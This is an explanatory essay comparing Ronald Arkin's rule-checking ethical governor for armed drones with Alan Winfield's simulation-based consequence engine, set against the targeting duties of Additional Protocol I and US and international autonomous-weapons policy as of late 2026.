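# Simulating outcomes or checking rules: two designs for ethical governors in lethal autonomous systems

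## What must a weapon decide before it may fire?

Most discussions of lethal autonomous weapon systems start from the American definition, though governments have never agreed on a single one. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator is watching and could stop it. A weapon that attacks only the targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous, however advanced its guidance.

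Some such weapons are decades old. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy began fitting to its ships in 1980, can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. Harpy, an Israeli drone with a built-in warhead, circles over an area until its receiver picks up an enemy radar, then dives on it. It cannot check whether the radar stands on a hospital roof. Both weapons target machines with a distinctive signature, so their makers could largely leave the protection of civilians to the officers who decide where and when to switch them on. That division of responsibility is harder to maintain when the targets are vehicles and people in a populated area. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) gives the example of Russia's V2U, an attack drone that, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, can search for and select targets with an onboard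 computer.

An ethical governor is a software component meant for this harder case. It sits between the machine's controller, which proposes actions to further the mission, and its actuators, the motors and firing circuits that carry them out. The name comes from the governor on a steam engine, which reduces the flow of steam when the engine runs too fast. In rough outline, an armed drone's software would build a picture of the scene from cameras and other sensors, and the controller would use that picture to propose an action, such as firing a particular missile at a particular truck. The command would then go to the governor instead of straight to the launcher. The governor could permit the command, block it, or change it, for instance by substituting a smaller warhead.

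The governor does not choose the mission, and it usually has no sensors of its own. If the perception software labels a school bus as a troop carrier, the governor evaluates an attack on a troop carrier, and it can approve the attack even if its reasoning is correct.

Researchers have built two kinds of ethical governor. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed one for armed machines that checks each proposed use of force against encoded laws of war and rules of engagement (a military's orders on when and how force may be used in a given mission). Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a "consequence engine", which simulates each available action and evaluates the predicted outcomes. Winfield's robots were unarmed and were meant to keep others from harm, so any lessons for warfare have to be extrapolated from that setting.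 Both designs remain laboratory prototypes.

### The duties in the treaty

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and governs wars between states, is the fullest written statement of what an attacker must settle before firing. More than 170 states have joined it. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel did neither, though both accept much of its content as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The duties fall on people. Article 57, for example, applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A drone, like a rifle, cannot break the treaty, and a governor could at most carry out some of the tests required of the people behind the weapon.

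Suppose an armed drone is circling above a country road. A pickup truck stands beside a farmhouse, and four people are near it, one holding something long and thin.

The first duty is distinction. Under Article 48, the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct operations only against military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A farmer who shoots at a patrol therefore loses protection while doing so and regains it afterwards, although lawyers disagree about how soon. Under Article 52, a truck is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances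 at the time. A fixed list of permitted targets is therefore inadequate, because the same truck may qualify while it carries mortar shells but not a week later, when it carries melons and nobody intends to put it to military use.

Attackers often cannot be sure whether a target is civilian. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52 contains a matching presumption for things normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. In case of doubt, the presumptions therefore protect both a farmhouse and a person holding a long thin object that might be a rifle or a hoe. The treaty does not specify how much doubt triggers the presumption. Britain, on ratifying in 1998, declared that it understood the Article 50 presumption to apply only where substantial doubt remained after a commander had assessed the available information.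 An officer can work with a word like "substantial", but a programmer has to turn it into some kind of threshold, and neither the treaty nor the British declaration supplies one.

Even if the four are soldiers, Article 41 forbids attacking any of them who is hors de combat ("out of the fight"). This covers anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot mount a defence because of wounds or sickness. The protection lasts only while the person abstains from hostile acts and does not try to escape. It applies when an attacker recognises, or in the circumstances "should" recognise, that the person is hors de combat, so an attacker who misses a plainly visible white flag cannot use that as an excuse.

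An attack on a lawful target must also be proportionate. Article 51(5)(b) bans an attack "which may be expected to cause" civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty thus accepts that a lawful attack may kill civilians, but it gives no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Proportionality depends on what the attacker could reasonably have expected at the time. If a family nobody could have known about was asleep in the farmhouse, their deaths do not make the attack disproportionate in retrospect. An attack that should have looked disproportionate beforehand is still unlawful even if the civilians happen to escape harm.

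Last come precautions, in Article 57, which reads more like a procedure than a rule. Attackers must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection;
- choose weapons and methods so as to avoid civilian harm, or at any rate to minimise it;
- refrain from an attack that would fail the proportionality test;
- cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, or that the harm would be excessive;
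- give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it;
- where several objectives would yield a similar military advantage, pick the one that endangers civilians least.

Some of these duties continue after launch. If a child walks up to the truck while the missile is in the air, and the operator can still steer the missile into a field, the operator must decide again whether to hit the truck.

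### Facts and forecasts

For software, the important difference among these duties is their form. Several are flat prohibitions. Nobody may attack a surrendering soldier or target a civilian, whatever the military advantage. Each ban depends on a present fact, such as whether the soldier has surrendered. A programmer can represent that fact as a predicate, a true-or-false statement about the situation that a rule can test. Once the answer is known, the rule requires no further weighing, although finding the answer may be extremely hard. Whether someone is "taking a direct part in hostilities", for example, can depend on what that person intends.

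Proportionality is also a prohibition, but its condition concerns the future, as the words "may be expected" and "anticipated" show. To apply it, someone has to estimate the civilian harm the attack would cause and the military advantage it would bring, then judge whether the harm is excessive in relation to the advantage. No sensor can detect any of these, so even a governor made only of rules must get a forecast from somewhere, even if it is only a number that a human planner entered before the mission. Several of the precautions also require a comparison. A planned strike minimises civilian harm only if no other available weapon, angle or time would cause less, and a component that can only approve or reject that one strike cannot check this.

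Moral philosophy has a similar division. Consequentialism holds that the right act is the one that leads, or can be expected to lead, to the best available outcome. Utilitarianism, its best-known version, measures outcomes by the well-being of everyone affected. A consequentialist has no objection in principle to doing harm if every alternative would be worse.

Deontic ethics, which philosophers more often call deontological ethics, judges an act by whether it respects duties and prohibitions. On this view, some acts, such as killing a prisoner to shorten a battle, are wrong even when they would produce better results.

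The Protocol has elements of both deontology and consequentialism. Article 41 is deontological in form. The proportionality rule requires the attacker to weigh consequences, but it only sets a limit. An attack within that limit complies with this rule even if the attacker had a better option.

### Policy in late 2026

American policy permits autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 directive to reporters, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. The central requirement of *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, as reproduced by ETO AGORA, is that designers let a weapon's commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. It requires rigorous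 verification of hardware and software, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive does not cover mines or cyber capabilities.

The directive does not require an ethical governor, and it is not obvious how one would count under it. The people who write a governor's rules, or choose the formula by which it ranks outcomes, exercise judgment over the use of force, but they do so months before the shot and far from it. This could be called human judgment at an appropriate level or the absence of human judgment when the facts come in, and the directive's phrase is loose enough to allow either reading.

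The policy is under revision. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and requires the Pentagon to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of rewriting it quickly and asked what safeguards would accompany any change that shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise their judgment. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a separate defence bill, which a Senate committee approved on June 10. The bill stresses human judgment and ultimate human responsibility but also urges the department to "maximize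 uses" of these technologies. The Pentagon's update was still pending when Tan wrote in late July.

American allies use other words for the same concern. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, lists the US phrase alongside the British and NATO ones. The British phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement", is no more precise than the American one.

International law does not yet contain a firmer rule. Talks on autonomous weapons have continued for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Their latest review conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, with a pledge to develop new rules within two years but no decision on whether those rules will be legally binding. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia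 and Israel were among those opposed, according to a Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026).

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account by a supporter of a treaty, describes how the wording changed on the last night of talks. A draft from about 2 a.m. would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 a.m. both had been removed. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Earlier in the week, delegates had also argued over whether a new text should mainly clarify existing law or add to it. That dispute matters more for governors, because both designs aim to make machines comply with existing legal duties. A new rule that a human must make the decision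 to attack would rule out leaving that decision to the software, however well it complied with those duties.

No armed force has publicly acknowledged fielding a weapon with an ethical governor of either design. This silence is only weak evidence that none exists. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss how the review process applied to any particular weapon, and in June 2026 DefenseScoop still found the department largely unforthcoming on the subject. Weapons in service do have cruder limits, such as a boundary around the area where they may attack, a cut-off time or a list of target types. One could call these limits primitive rule-checking, but checking a boundary on a map does not detect that the man beside the truck has put his hands up, or predict what the blast would do to the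 farmhouse.

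## How does a rule-checking governor permit or block a shot?

A governor needs more than a boundary on a map to avoid shooting a man with his hands up. Arkin tried to supply the rest as explicit rules, and in 2009 he, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan described a working prototype at Georgia Tech. The US Army Research Office paid for the work. In his final report to that office, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) called the goal an artificial "conscience" that would keep a robot within the laws of war and its rules of engagement. According to a survey of such systems, *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the Georgia Tech group generally gets credit for the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

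The prototype ran only in MissionLab, the laboratory's software for planning and simulating robot missions. It governed a simulated drone that carried missiles and 500-pound bombs. The drone's controller proposed an attack on every enemy target it identified. Arkin's group designed the controller this way so that the governor would have attacks to block. They expected the controller of any real system to have ethical limits of its own.

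### Turning a scene into statements

The governor receives each proposal to fire along with data from the drone's sensors, information about the target, the geographical limits of the mission and any available outside intelligence. A module called the evidence generator converts this information into assertions, short statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (an area where the mission's orders allow attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility". It posts them on an "evidence blackboard", a shared memory that the rest of the governor reads. The generator recomputes the blackboard every time the controller proposes an action, so the verdict depends on the latest data.

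Everything else depends on the assertion that the target is "sufficiently discriminated", meaning that the system has identified it with enough certainty. In Arkin's design, the perception software describes each relevant object with a pair (*p*, λ), where *p* is a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and λ measures certainty. Before the mission, someone sets a threshold τ for each class. The governor blocks a shot at any target whose λ stays below τ, though the drone may manoeuvre for a better view.

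Suppose the software classes the four people beside the pickup truck as combatants with λ = 0.90 (the numbers here are invented). The governor blocks the shot on a mission with τ = 0.95, but the same picture passes the first test on a mission with τ = 0.85.

The treaty does not specify how much doubt makes a person count as a civilian, so in practice whoever sets τ decides this for the mission before anyone has seen the target. Once λ clears τ, the blackboard holds only the assertion, without its certainty value, so the rules treat a target identified with a certainty of 0.951 exactly like one at 0.999.

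### What a law becomes in software

The governor stores each law or order as a record called a constraint. This is the one that protects cultural sites:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | A sentence explaining the ban on attacking cultural property |
| Classification | A category for sorting constraints, such as discrimination or proportionality |
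| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The verdict depends on the type, the active flag and the logical form. The descriptions are for people who want to learn why the governor blocked or allowed a shot, and for a separate component, the responsibility advisor.

The rule's full description concerns attacks on cultural property, but its logical form blocks an attack on anything near such property. The encoded rule is therefore stricter than the law, which does not ban every attack on soldiers standing beside a museum. The designers must also choose how close counts as near, and they make that choice in the evidence generator, where a lawyer checking the rule's wording would not find it.

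The design stores constraints in two databases. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, which rarely change, and editing them requires two-key permission. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. Staff use the active flag to choose which rules of engagement apply. The design also uses this flag for operator overrides, which give people some power to switch a rule off.

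### The order of the checks

The algorithm runs only while the drone has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and someone has accepted responsibility. It then makes four checks in a fixed order.

1. **Discrimination.** If the target is not sufficiently discriminated, the drone may not fire.
2. **Prohibitions.** A logic engine called the constraint interpreter evaluates every active prohibition against the blackboard. All of them must come out false, and a single true one blocks the shot. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the algorithm has the drone notify friendly forces to take a prisoner.
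3. **Obligations.** The interpreter evaluates the active obligations, and at least one must come out true. Otherwise the drone holds fire and continues its mission.
4. **Proportionality.** A collateral damage estimator looks for a weapon and release point that would keep the expected harm acceptable given the target's importance. If it finds none, the drone may not fire.

Write *D* for sufficient discrimination, *F*₁ to *F*ₘ for the prohibitions, *O*₁ to *O*ₙ for the obligations and *P* for a successful proportionality search. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the governor permits fire only when this is true:

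*D* ∧ ¬(*F*₁ ∨ *F*₂ ∨ … ∨ *F*ₘ) ∧ (*O*₁ ∨ *O*₂ ∨ … ∨ *O*ₙ) ∧ *P*

Arkin's governor is unusual in requiring an obligation before it permits a shot. It holds fire unless an order positively calls for the attack, whereas a simpler governor would permit whatever no rule forbids. In a 2017 chapter for UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, Arkin described this as a positive constraint that comes from a human commander and must be present before any attack. The laws of war forbid many attacks but require none, so the design's long-term memory contains only prohibitions, and every obligation comes from the rules of engagement.

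This arrangement makes forgetting to load any obligations much safer than forgetting a prohibition. If the staff load no obligations, the third check always fails and the drone returns without firing its missiles. If they forget a prohibition, nothing in the second check compensates for the omission, and the drone may fire on something that the missing rule protected.

A positive obligation is still a weaker safeguard than a commander's approval of each shot. One obligation in the prototype required the system to engage enemy convoys. Whoever writes such an order has judged convoys in general without seeing the particular convoy to be attacked. The Pentagon's directive leaves open whether that amounts to "appropriate levels of human judgment." The obligation also removes the freedom a soldier may sometimes have to let a lawful target go out of pity, because the algorithm has no branch for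 that.

When a shot fails the second or third check, the interpreter sends a suppression message to the "lethality permitter", the gate between the controller and the actuators. The permitter replaces the attack with a nonlethal action. In the prototype, the drone resumes its route. The governor also reports the failed constraint to the planning software, so that the drone or a human commander can try something else.

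### A funeral in the kill zone

In one of the two demonstrations that Arkin's group described in detail, a simulated drone flies a "hunter-killer" mission along a fixed path, with permission to attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside two kill zones. At a cemetery in the first zone, the drone finds enemy soldiers gathered for a funeral and identifies them with confidence, and the controller proposes to attack.

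The evidence generator posts, among other things, that:

- the target is inside the kill zone;
- the target is discriminated;
- the target is a muster, the military word for an assembled group;
- the target is near a cultural landmark.

The interpreter then evaluates the active prohibitions. The ban on attacks outside the mission's boundaries evaluates to false because the soldiers are inside the kill zone, and the ban on attacking hospitals is also false. The cultural rule requires two assertions, a discriminated target and a nearby landmark. The blackboard contains both, because the prototype counts a cemetery as a landmark. The rule therefore evaluates to true, and the interpreter stops before reaching the obligations or the collateral damage estimate. The permitter cancels the attack, and the planning software receives the name of the constraint responsible.

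US forces in southern Afghanistan had faced a similar choice in July 2006. They considered bombing more than 100 Taliban fighters but held off after determining that the group was on the grounds of a cemetery, probably burying comrades killed earlier that day, according to CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban*. NBC News, which published a photograph of the group, reported that officers had wanted to use missiles from a Predator drone but that rules of engagement barred attacks on cemeteries. The military gave no reason for the decision in its statement.

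If NBC's report was accurate, the officers applied much the same rule as the prototype. But they had to work out where the fighters were and what they were doing, and CBS News quotes the military's statement that this took observation "over a significant period of time". The prototype received the equivalent facts from a simulator. If the cemetery had been missing from the prototype's data, the assertion about a landmark would not have appeared, the prohibition would have been false, and the attack would have moved on to the next check.

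The military decided against a strike "at that specific location and time", and the governor's refusal is just as narrow. Because the generator recomputes its assertions, the prohibition ends once the fighters have walked far enough from the graves. The drone may then attack them if they are still inside the kill zone, an obligation covers them, and the strike passes the proportionality check.

### What the prototype takes for granted

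The prototype expresses its rules in propositional logic, which joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not". Such rules cannot refer to "every person within fifty metres" or compare two quantities, so the evidence generator must do that work first and pass on the result as true or false. Arkin's design also allowed for deontic logic, a richer system with operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. His group expected that others could substitute a better reasoning engine without changing the rest of the design.

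A better engine would not fix a wrong assertion. Arkin's group acknowledged a major assumption, that machines will be able to identify targets accurately in the confusion of battle and report how certain they are. The two demonstrations show that the logic gives the intended verdict when its inputs are right, but neither tests that assumption. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that someone or something has to classify the situation before any coded rule applies, and that the hard cases arise in this classification, such as a soldier who has surrendered or a civilian who has joined the fighting. The algorithm has a branch for prisoners, but a wounded man reaches it only if the perception software has detected that he is wounded.

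Even if perception worked perfectly, somebody would still have to write the logical forms, and Schieman (2022), a philosopher at West Point, doubts in *LAWS and the Law* that the law can simply be transcribed into them. For example, the Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing or wounding enemies "treacherously". The US Army's 1956 field manual interprets this as a ban on assassination and on putting a price on an enemy's head, which a programmer working from the treaty's wording alone would be unlikely to guess.

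Rules can also conflict, and Arkin's algorithm resolves explicit conflicts by letting any prohibition override any obligation. The Geneva Conventions, for example, protect marked medical vehicles. Schieman writes that rules of engagement in counterinsurgency campaigns have often let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles that seemed to be carrying away the wounded, because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons. That order is legally defensible, although it goes against the purpose of the protection. The algorithm would detect no conflict in this case, because an unmarked vehicle does not trigger the prohibition.

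One could avoid writing rules by training a machine on examples of lawful conduct. Schieman has some sympathy for the idea but thinks that such a machine would at best learn something close to the ban on targeting civilians, and that nobody could be confident of what it had learned. This is a point in favour of Arkin's approach, because people can read a written constraint even if it is badly written.

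### Better than soldiers?

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin compares machines with human soldiers and thinks machines can behave more ethically, though he does not expect them to be perfect. His main evidence is a 2006 Army survey of troops in Iraq. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines said noncombatants deserve dignity and respect. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* gives the same figures. More than a third of each group would allow torture to save a comrade or obtain important information, and 17% would treat all noncombatants as insurgents.

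Arkin contrasts this record with six advantages a machine could have. It need not protect itself, so it can wait when unsure of a target. It could carry sensors better than human senses, and combine information from more sources in less time. Its designers can leave out fear and anger. It need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the habit of forcing new information into a story one already believes, which may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It could also watch the human soldiers around it and report their offences, which might make them behave better.

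Most of these are advantages of robots or sensors, and a robot could have them without a governor. The governor matters most for the first. An army can accept a very high τ when hesitating risks a drone instead of a soldier's life. Commanders would have to decide whether to set it that high, knowing that the drone would then let more real enemies go.

The soldiers in the survey are also a poor comparison for an armed drone. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) breaks down the answers of 1,320 soldiers in the 2006 survey. Thirteen per cent had damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily, 6% had hit or kicked a noncombatant for no good reason, and 37% had insulted or cursed noncombatants to their faces. This is misconduct by troops who search houses and man checkpoints, and a governor on a drone's missile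 launcher would prevent none of it unless the drone replaced the troops. Crews who fly armed drones by remote control would be a closer comparison, but the survey has no figures on them.

Human conduct can improve, too. Warner and colleagues studied a brigade in Iraq whose leaders ran 60- to 90-minute sessions on battlefield ethics, built around clips from war films such as *Platoon*. Before the training, 13.6% of 397 soldiers reported damaging or destroying property unnecessarily. About three months after it, 5.0% of 421 did so. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. The training may not explain all of the improvement, because the brigade had no untrained comparison group, the soldiers were reporting on themselves, and the two surveys took place at different points in a long deployment. Even so, the human record that Arkin wants machines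 to beat looks less fixed than his argument requires. Schieman adds that soldiers who break the law nearly always understand what it requires, which no machine has yet done.

Arkin later narrowed the claim. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he calls the prototype "baby-steps" and says that identifying targets and recognising people who are hors de combat remain profound technical challenges. He supports a moratorium on deployment until the technology meets international standards. He expects such machines to work in narrow, well-defined situations in wars between states long before they can handle a counterinsurgency. But his figures on misconduct come from Iraq in 2006, which was a counterinsurgency, so they don't describe the kind of war where he expects the machines to work first. In his 2017 chapter for UNODA, he guessed that battlefield use was "likely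 a decade or two away", which would mean 2027 at the earliest.

An online survey that Arkin ran for the Army project suggests that a robot that is "better than a soldier" may still not satisfy people. The typical respondent was a young, educated man who liked robots, yet 66% of respondents wanted robots held to higher ethical standards than soldiers, and 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a human life in open warfare or covert operations. Respondents were more favourable to the governor's central function, and 59% said that an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical.

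### Executable orders since 2009

Arkin's group next adapted the governor for a non-military use, a small humanoid robot that monitors conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers, with rules from occupational therapy manuals. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School used similar constraints to keep unmanned submarines out of forbidden areas. More recent designs add machine learning. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) describes the development from Arkin's governor to "neuro-symbolic" governors and an architecture called GRACE, which combine learned estimates of risk with explicit reasoning about obligations.

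With a language model, a system can apply rules written in plain English, without a programmer first turning terms such as "hostile intent" into logical predicates. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) uses a language model to direct military devices at a security checkpoint. The system retrieves relevant rules from a numbered list and uses them both to constrain and to check the model's decisions. The first rule forbids lethal or violent force "unless hostile intent is confirmed by sensor evidence", and the tenth calls for defensive monitoring whenever intent is ambiguous. The verdict depends on how a language model interprets "hostile intent", whereas Arkin's interpreter would always return the same answer to the same assertions.

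None of the ten rules of engagement in the checkpoint example obliges the system to use force, so they contain no counterpart to Arkin's third check. The checkpoint rules also forbid operators to override the safety rules and rules of engagement, which Arkin's design allows.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design closer to the 2009 prototype, the "Autonomy Under Law Architecture", which is mainly for commercial AI agents but has a section on defence. A planner would write a mission order in the usual format and pair its paragraphs with fixed rules, each stating a condition, the act it permits or forbids and any notice it requires. Arkin's constraint record also pairs text for people with logic for the machine. Software called a legal interlock would apply the rules before the system acts, and on a drone a dedicated chip would enforce them even when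 the radio link is down. For some classes of attack, each designated officer would have a separately run interlock, and the system could use force only if all of them allowed it, whereas Arkin's third check requires only one obligation to be true.

In their worked military example, Blycha and colleagues describe a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, whose chip blocks any manoeuvre outside the limits of its mission plan. They leave lethal autonomous weapons to a second paper.

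## How does a robot choose by simulating outcomes?

Of Arkin's four checks, only the last, the collateral damage estimate, predicts outcomes. Winfield's consequence engine starts with a prediction and uses it to narrow the robot's options. Winfield gives a practical reason for this approach in Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot*. A robot can estimate consequences with a simulator, but he finds it much harder to see how anyone would build a robot with deontic (rule-based) ethics. Arkin's prototype suggests that prohibitions are not so hard to build in, at least when something else supplies the facts.

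None of his group's robots was armed, and other robots stood in for the people they had to protect.

### The loop

Winfield (2014), in *Robots with Internal Models*, sets out the basic design. The robot has an internal model, a simulation of itself, its surroundings and anyone else moving in them. The model includes a copy of the robot's own controller, so that the simulated robot reacts to an obstacle as the real one would. The engine then runs through a cycle:

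1. A tracker supplies the current positions and movements of the robot and everything near it, and the engine sets the internal model to match.
2. The controller supplies a list of candidate actions.
3. The engine simulates one action for a fixed time, records the result, resets the model to the same starting point and simulates the next.
4. An evaluation rule turns the recorded results into a list of acceptable actions.
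5. The controller picks the action on that list that best serves the robot's task.

The next cycle starts from fresh positions and keeps nothing from the last one.

The engine runs alongside the controller, which can drive the robot without it. Winfield argues that adding the engine therefore cannot make a robot less safe, because it only removes options. If it wrongly rejects a safe action, the robot is more cautious than it needs to be, and if it wrongly passes a dangerous one, the robot does what it would have done without the engine. But this assumes that a safe option always remains. If the engine wrongly rejects standing still, the robot has to do something else, which in Winfield's best-known example means running into a person.

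### A robot, a person and a hole

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot has four possible actions. Its engine simulates each one and gives the robot and the person each a danger score, where 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for person | Predicted outcome |
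|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls |

A robot that protected only itself would turn left or stand still, and the person would fall. The evaluation rule prevents this:

- If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, output the actions that are safe for the robot.
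- Otherwise, output the action or actions with the least dangerous outcome for the person.

The person's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10. Because they differ, the rule ignores the robot's scores and selects the action with the person's lowest score, 4. That action is ahead right, so the robot drives into the person to stop her from falling. The engine still only removes options, but here it leaves just one, so in effect it decides what the robot does.

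The rule uses the person's scores only to rank the actions. If the collision scored 9 instead of 4, the robot would still collide with her, because 9 is less than 10. It would also drive itself into the hole to save her from a bump. The scores also leave out probabilities, so a likely fall counts as 10. If the person was about to stop and look at her phone, the forecast is wrong and the robot hits her unnecessarily, whereas a robot without the engine might have stood still.

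Winfield and colleagues point out that their rule resembles Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They do not suggest that an ethicist would consider the robot ethical.

### Thirty simulations every half-second

The group tested this with e-pucks, small wheeled research robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. Robot A, named after Asimov, had the consequence engine. Robot H, which stood in for the human, could steer around obstacles but could not detect the "hole", a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software.

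Much of A's equipment was outside its body. Motion-capture cameras tracked both robots, and the simulator ran on a laptop connected to A over wifi. The programmers had entered the hole's position in advance, so A could not have responded to a new hole.

Computing power limited how much A could simulate. The engine ran twice a second, which left half a second for each cycle, and the simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time. The group chose to look 10 seconds ahead, a period in which H travels about 70 centimetres. That gives:

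number of actions = simulator speed × cycle time ÷ horizon = 600 × 0.5 ÷ 10 = 30

With a horizon of 20 seconds, the robot could have simulated only 15 actions. The group used its 30 actions to cover a grid of possible destinations around the hole and A's goal.

Greater fidelity, meaning more realistic detail in the simulation, also takes more computing time. Winfield gives the example of ECCE-Robot, a humanoid whose complex body imitates human anatomy. Its internal simulation ran at about a quarter of real-time speed on a workstation. At that speed, a 10-second forecast takes about 40 seconds, and by then the person has already fallen into the hole. Too little detail widens what roboticists call the reality gap, the difference between what happens in the simulator and what happens in the real world.

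The e-puck group settled for a crude forecast that H would keep moving in a straight line at its current speed. The real H did not move in an exactly straight line, but A made a new forecast every half-second, and the errors shrank as the two robots got closer.

The group also needed a formula to score the 30 actions. One term favoured moves towards A's goal, and a stronger one favoured moves towards any robot the simulation showed to be in danger. Winfield and colleagues say the second term was not strictly necessary but significantly improved A's reaction times. By including it, the designers partly told the robot how to perform a rescue instead of leaving it to find one by simulation.

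### One in danger, then two

When robot A was alone in the arena, it avoided the hole in every run. The group then added robot H, the stand-in, and pointed it straight at the hole. A left its route, cut in front of H and then continued to its goal. This worked every time, but it depended on H's own obstacle avoidance, which made H swerve. A stand-in that ignored A or drove around it would have been a harder test.

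In the last trial, two stand-ins headed for the hole from the same distance. Winfield and colleagues ran it 33 times. Robot A saved at least one stand-in in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Winfield's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014) reports that A rescued exactly one in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

Robot A had enough time to save one of the other two robots in every run. Videos of the failed runs showed A starting towards one robot, then turning towards the other and losing the time it needed, which Winfield calls dithering. The two rescues scored almost the same, so a tiny change in position could change which scored higher, and the engine had no record that A had already set off. Most of the successes were luck, because the robots never started at exactly the same place and moment. Sometimes the engine detected danger to one robot slightly earlier, and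 A was on its way before the engine detected danger to the other.

Each of A's half-second choices was defensible on the scores, but the sequence went wrong, and no part of the engine evaluated the sequence. *Mechanical Conscience* extends this criticism to both kinds of governor and proposes keeping a running total of violations across all of a machine's behaviour.

A simpler remedy would be for the robot to remember its first choice and stick to it. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, call that "just as bad". The judgment seems too harsh for their own trial, where sticking to either choice would probably have saved someone. It is fair in general, because a robot that never reconsiders would keep heading for its first choice after the rescue had become hopeless. The researchers could also have added a tie-break, such as always saving the robot on the left, but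 they deliberately left it out because they thought such a rule needs an ethical justification and engineers should not settle it alone.

### A crowded corridor

Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, tested the engine on the robot's own safety. An e-puck had to cross a corridor about two metres long in which five other e-pucks were moving about at random. For comparison, the same robot also made the trip without the engine, driving straight ahead and swerving only when another robot was a few centimetres away. Blum and colleagues counted the robot as in danger whenever another came within 22 centimetres. They ran each version 54 times with real robots and 88 times entirely in simulation, with these average results:

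| | Real, no engine | Real, with engine | Simulated, no engine | Simulated, with engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time in danger | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.3% |
| Distance covered | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |
| Time taken | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |

The engine reduced the danger to the real robot by more than 90%, but the robot took about 60% longer to cross. In *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots* (Robohub, 2018), Winfield rounds the remaining danger down to zero, which is fair for the simulated robots but less so for the real ones.

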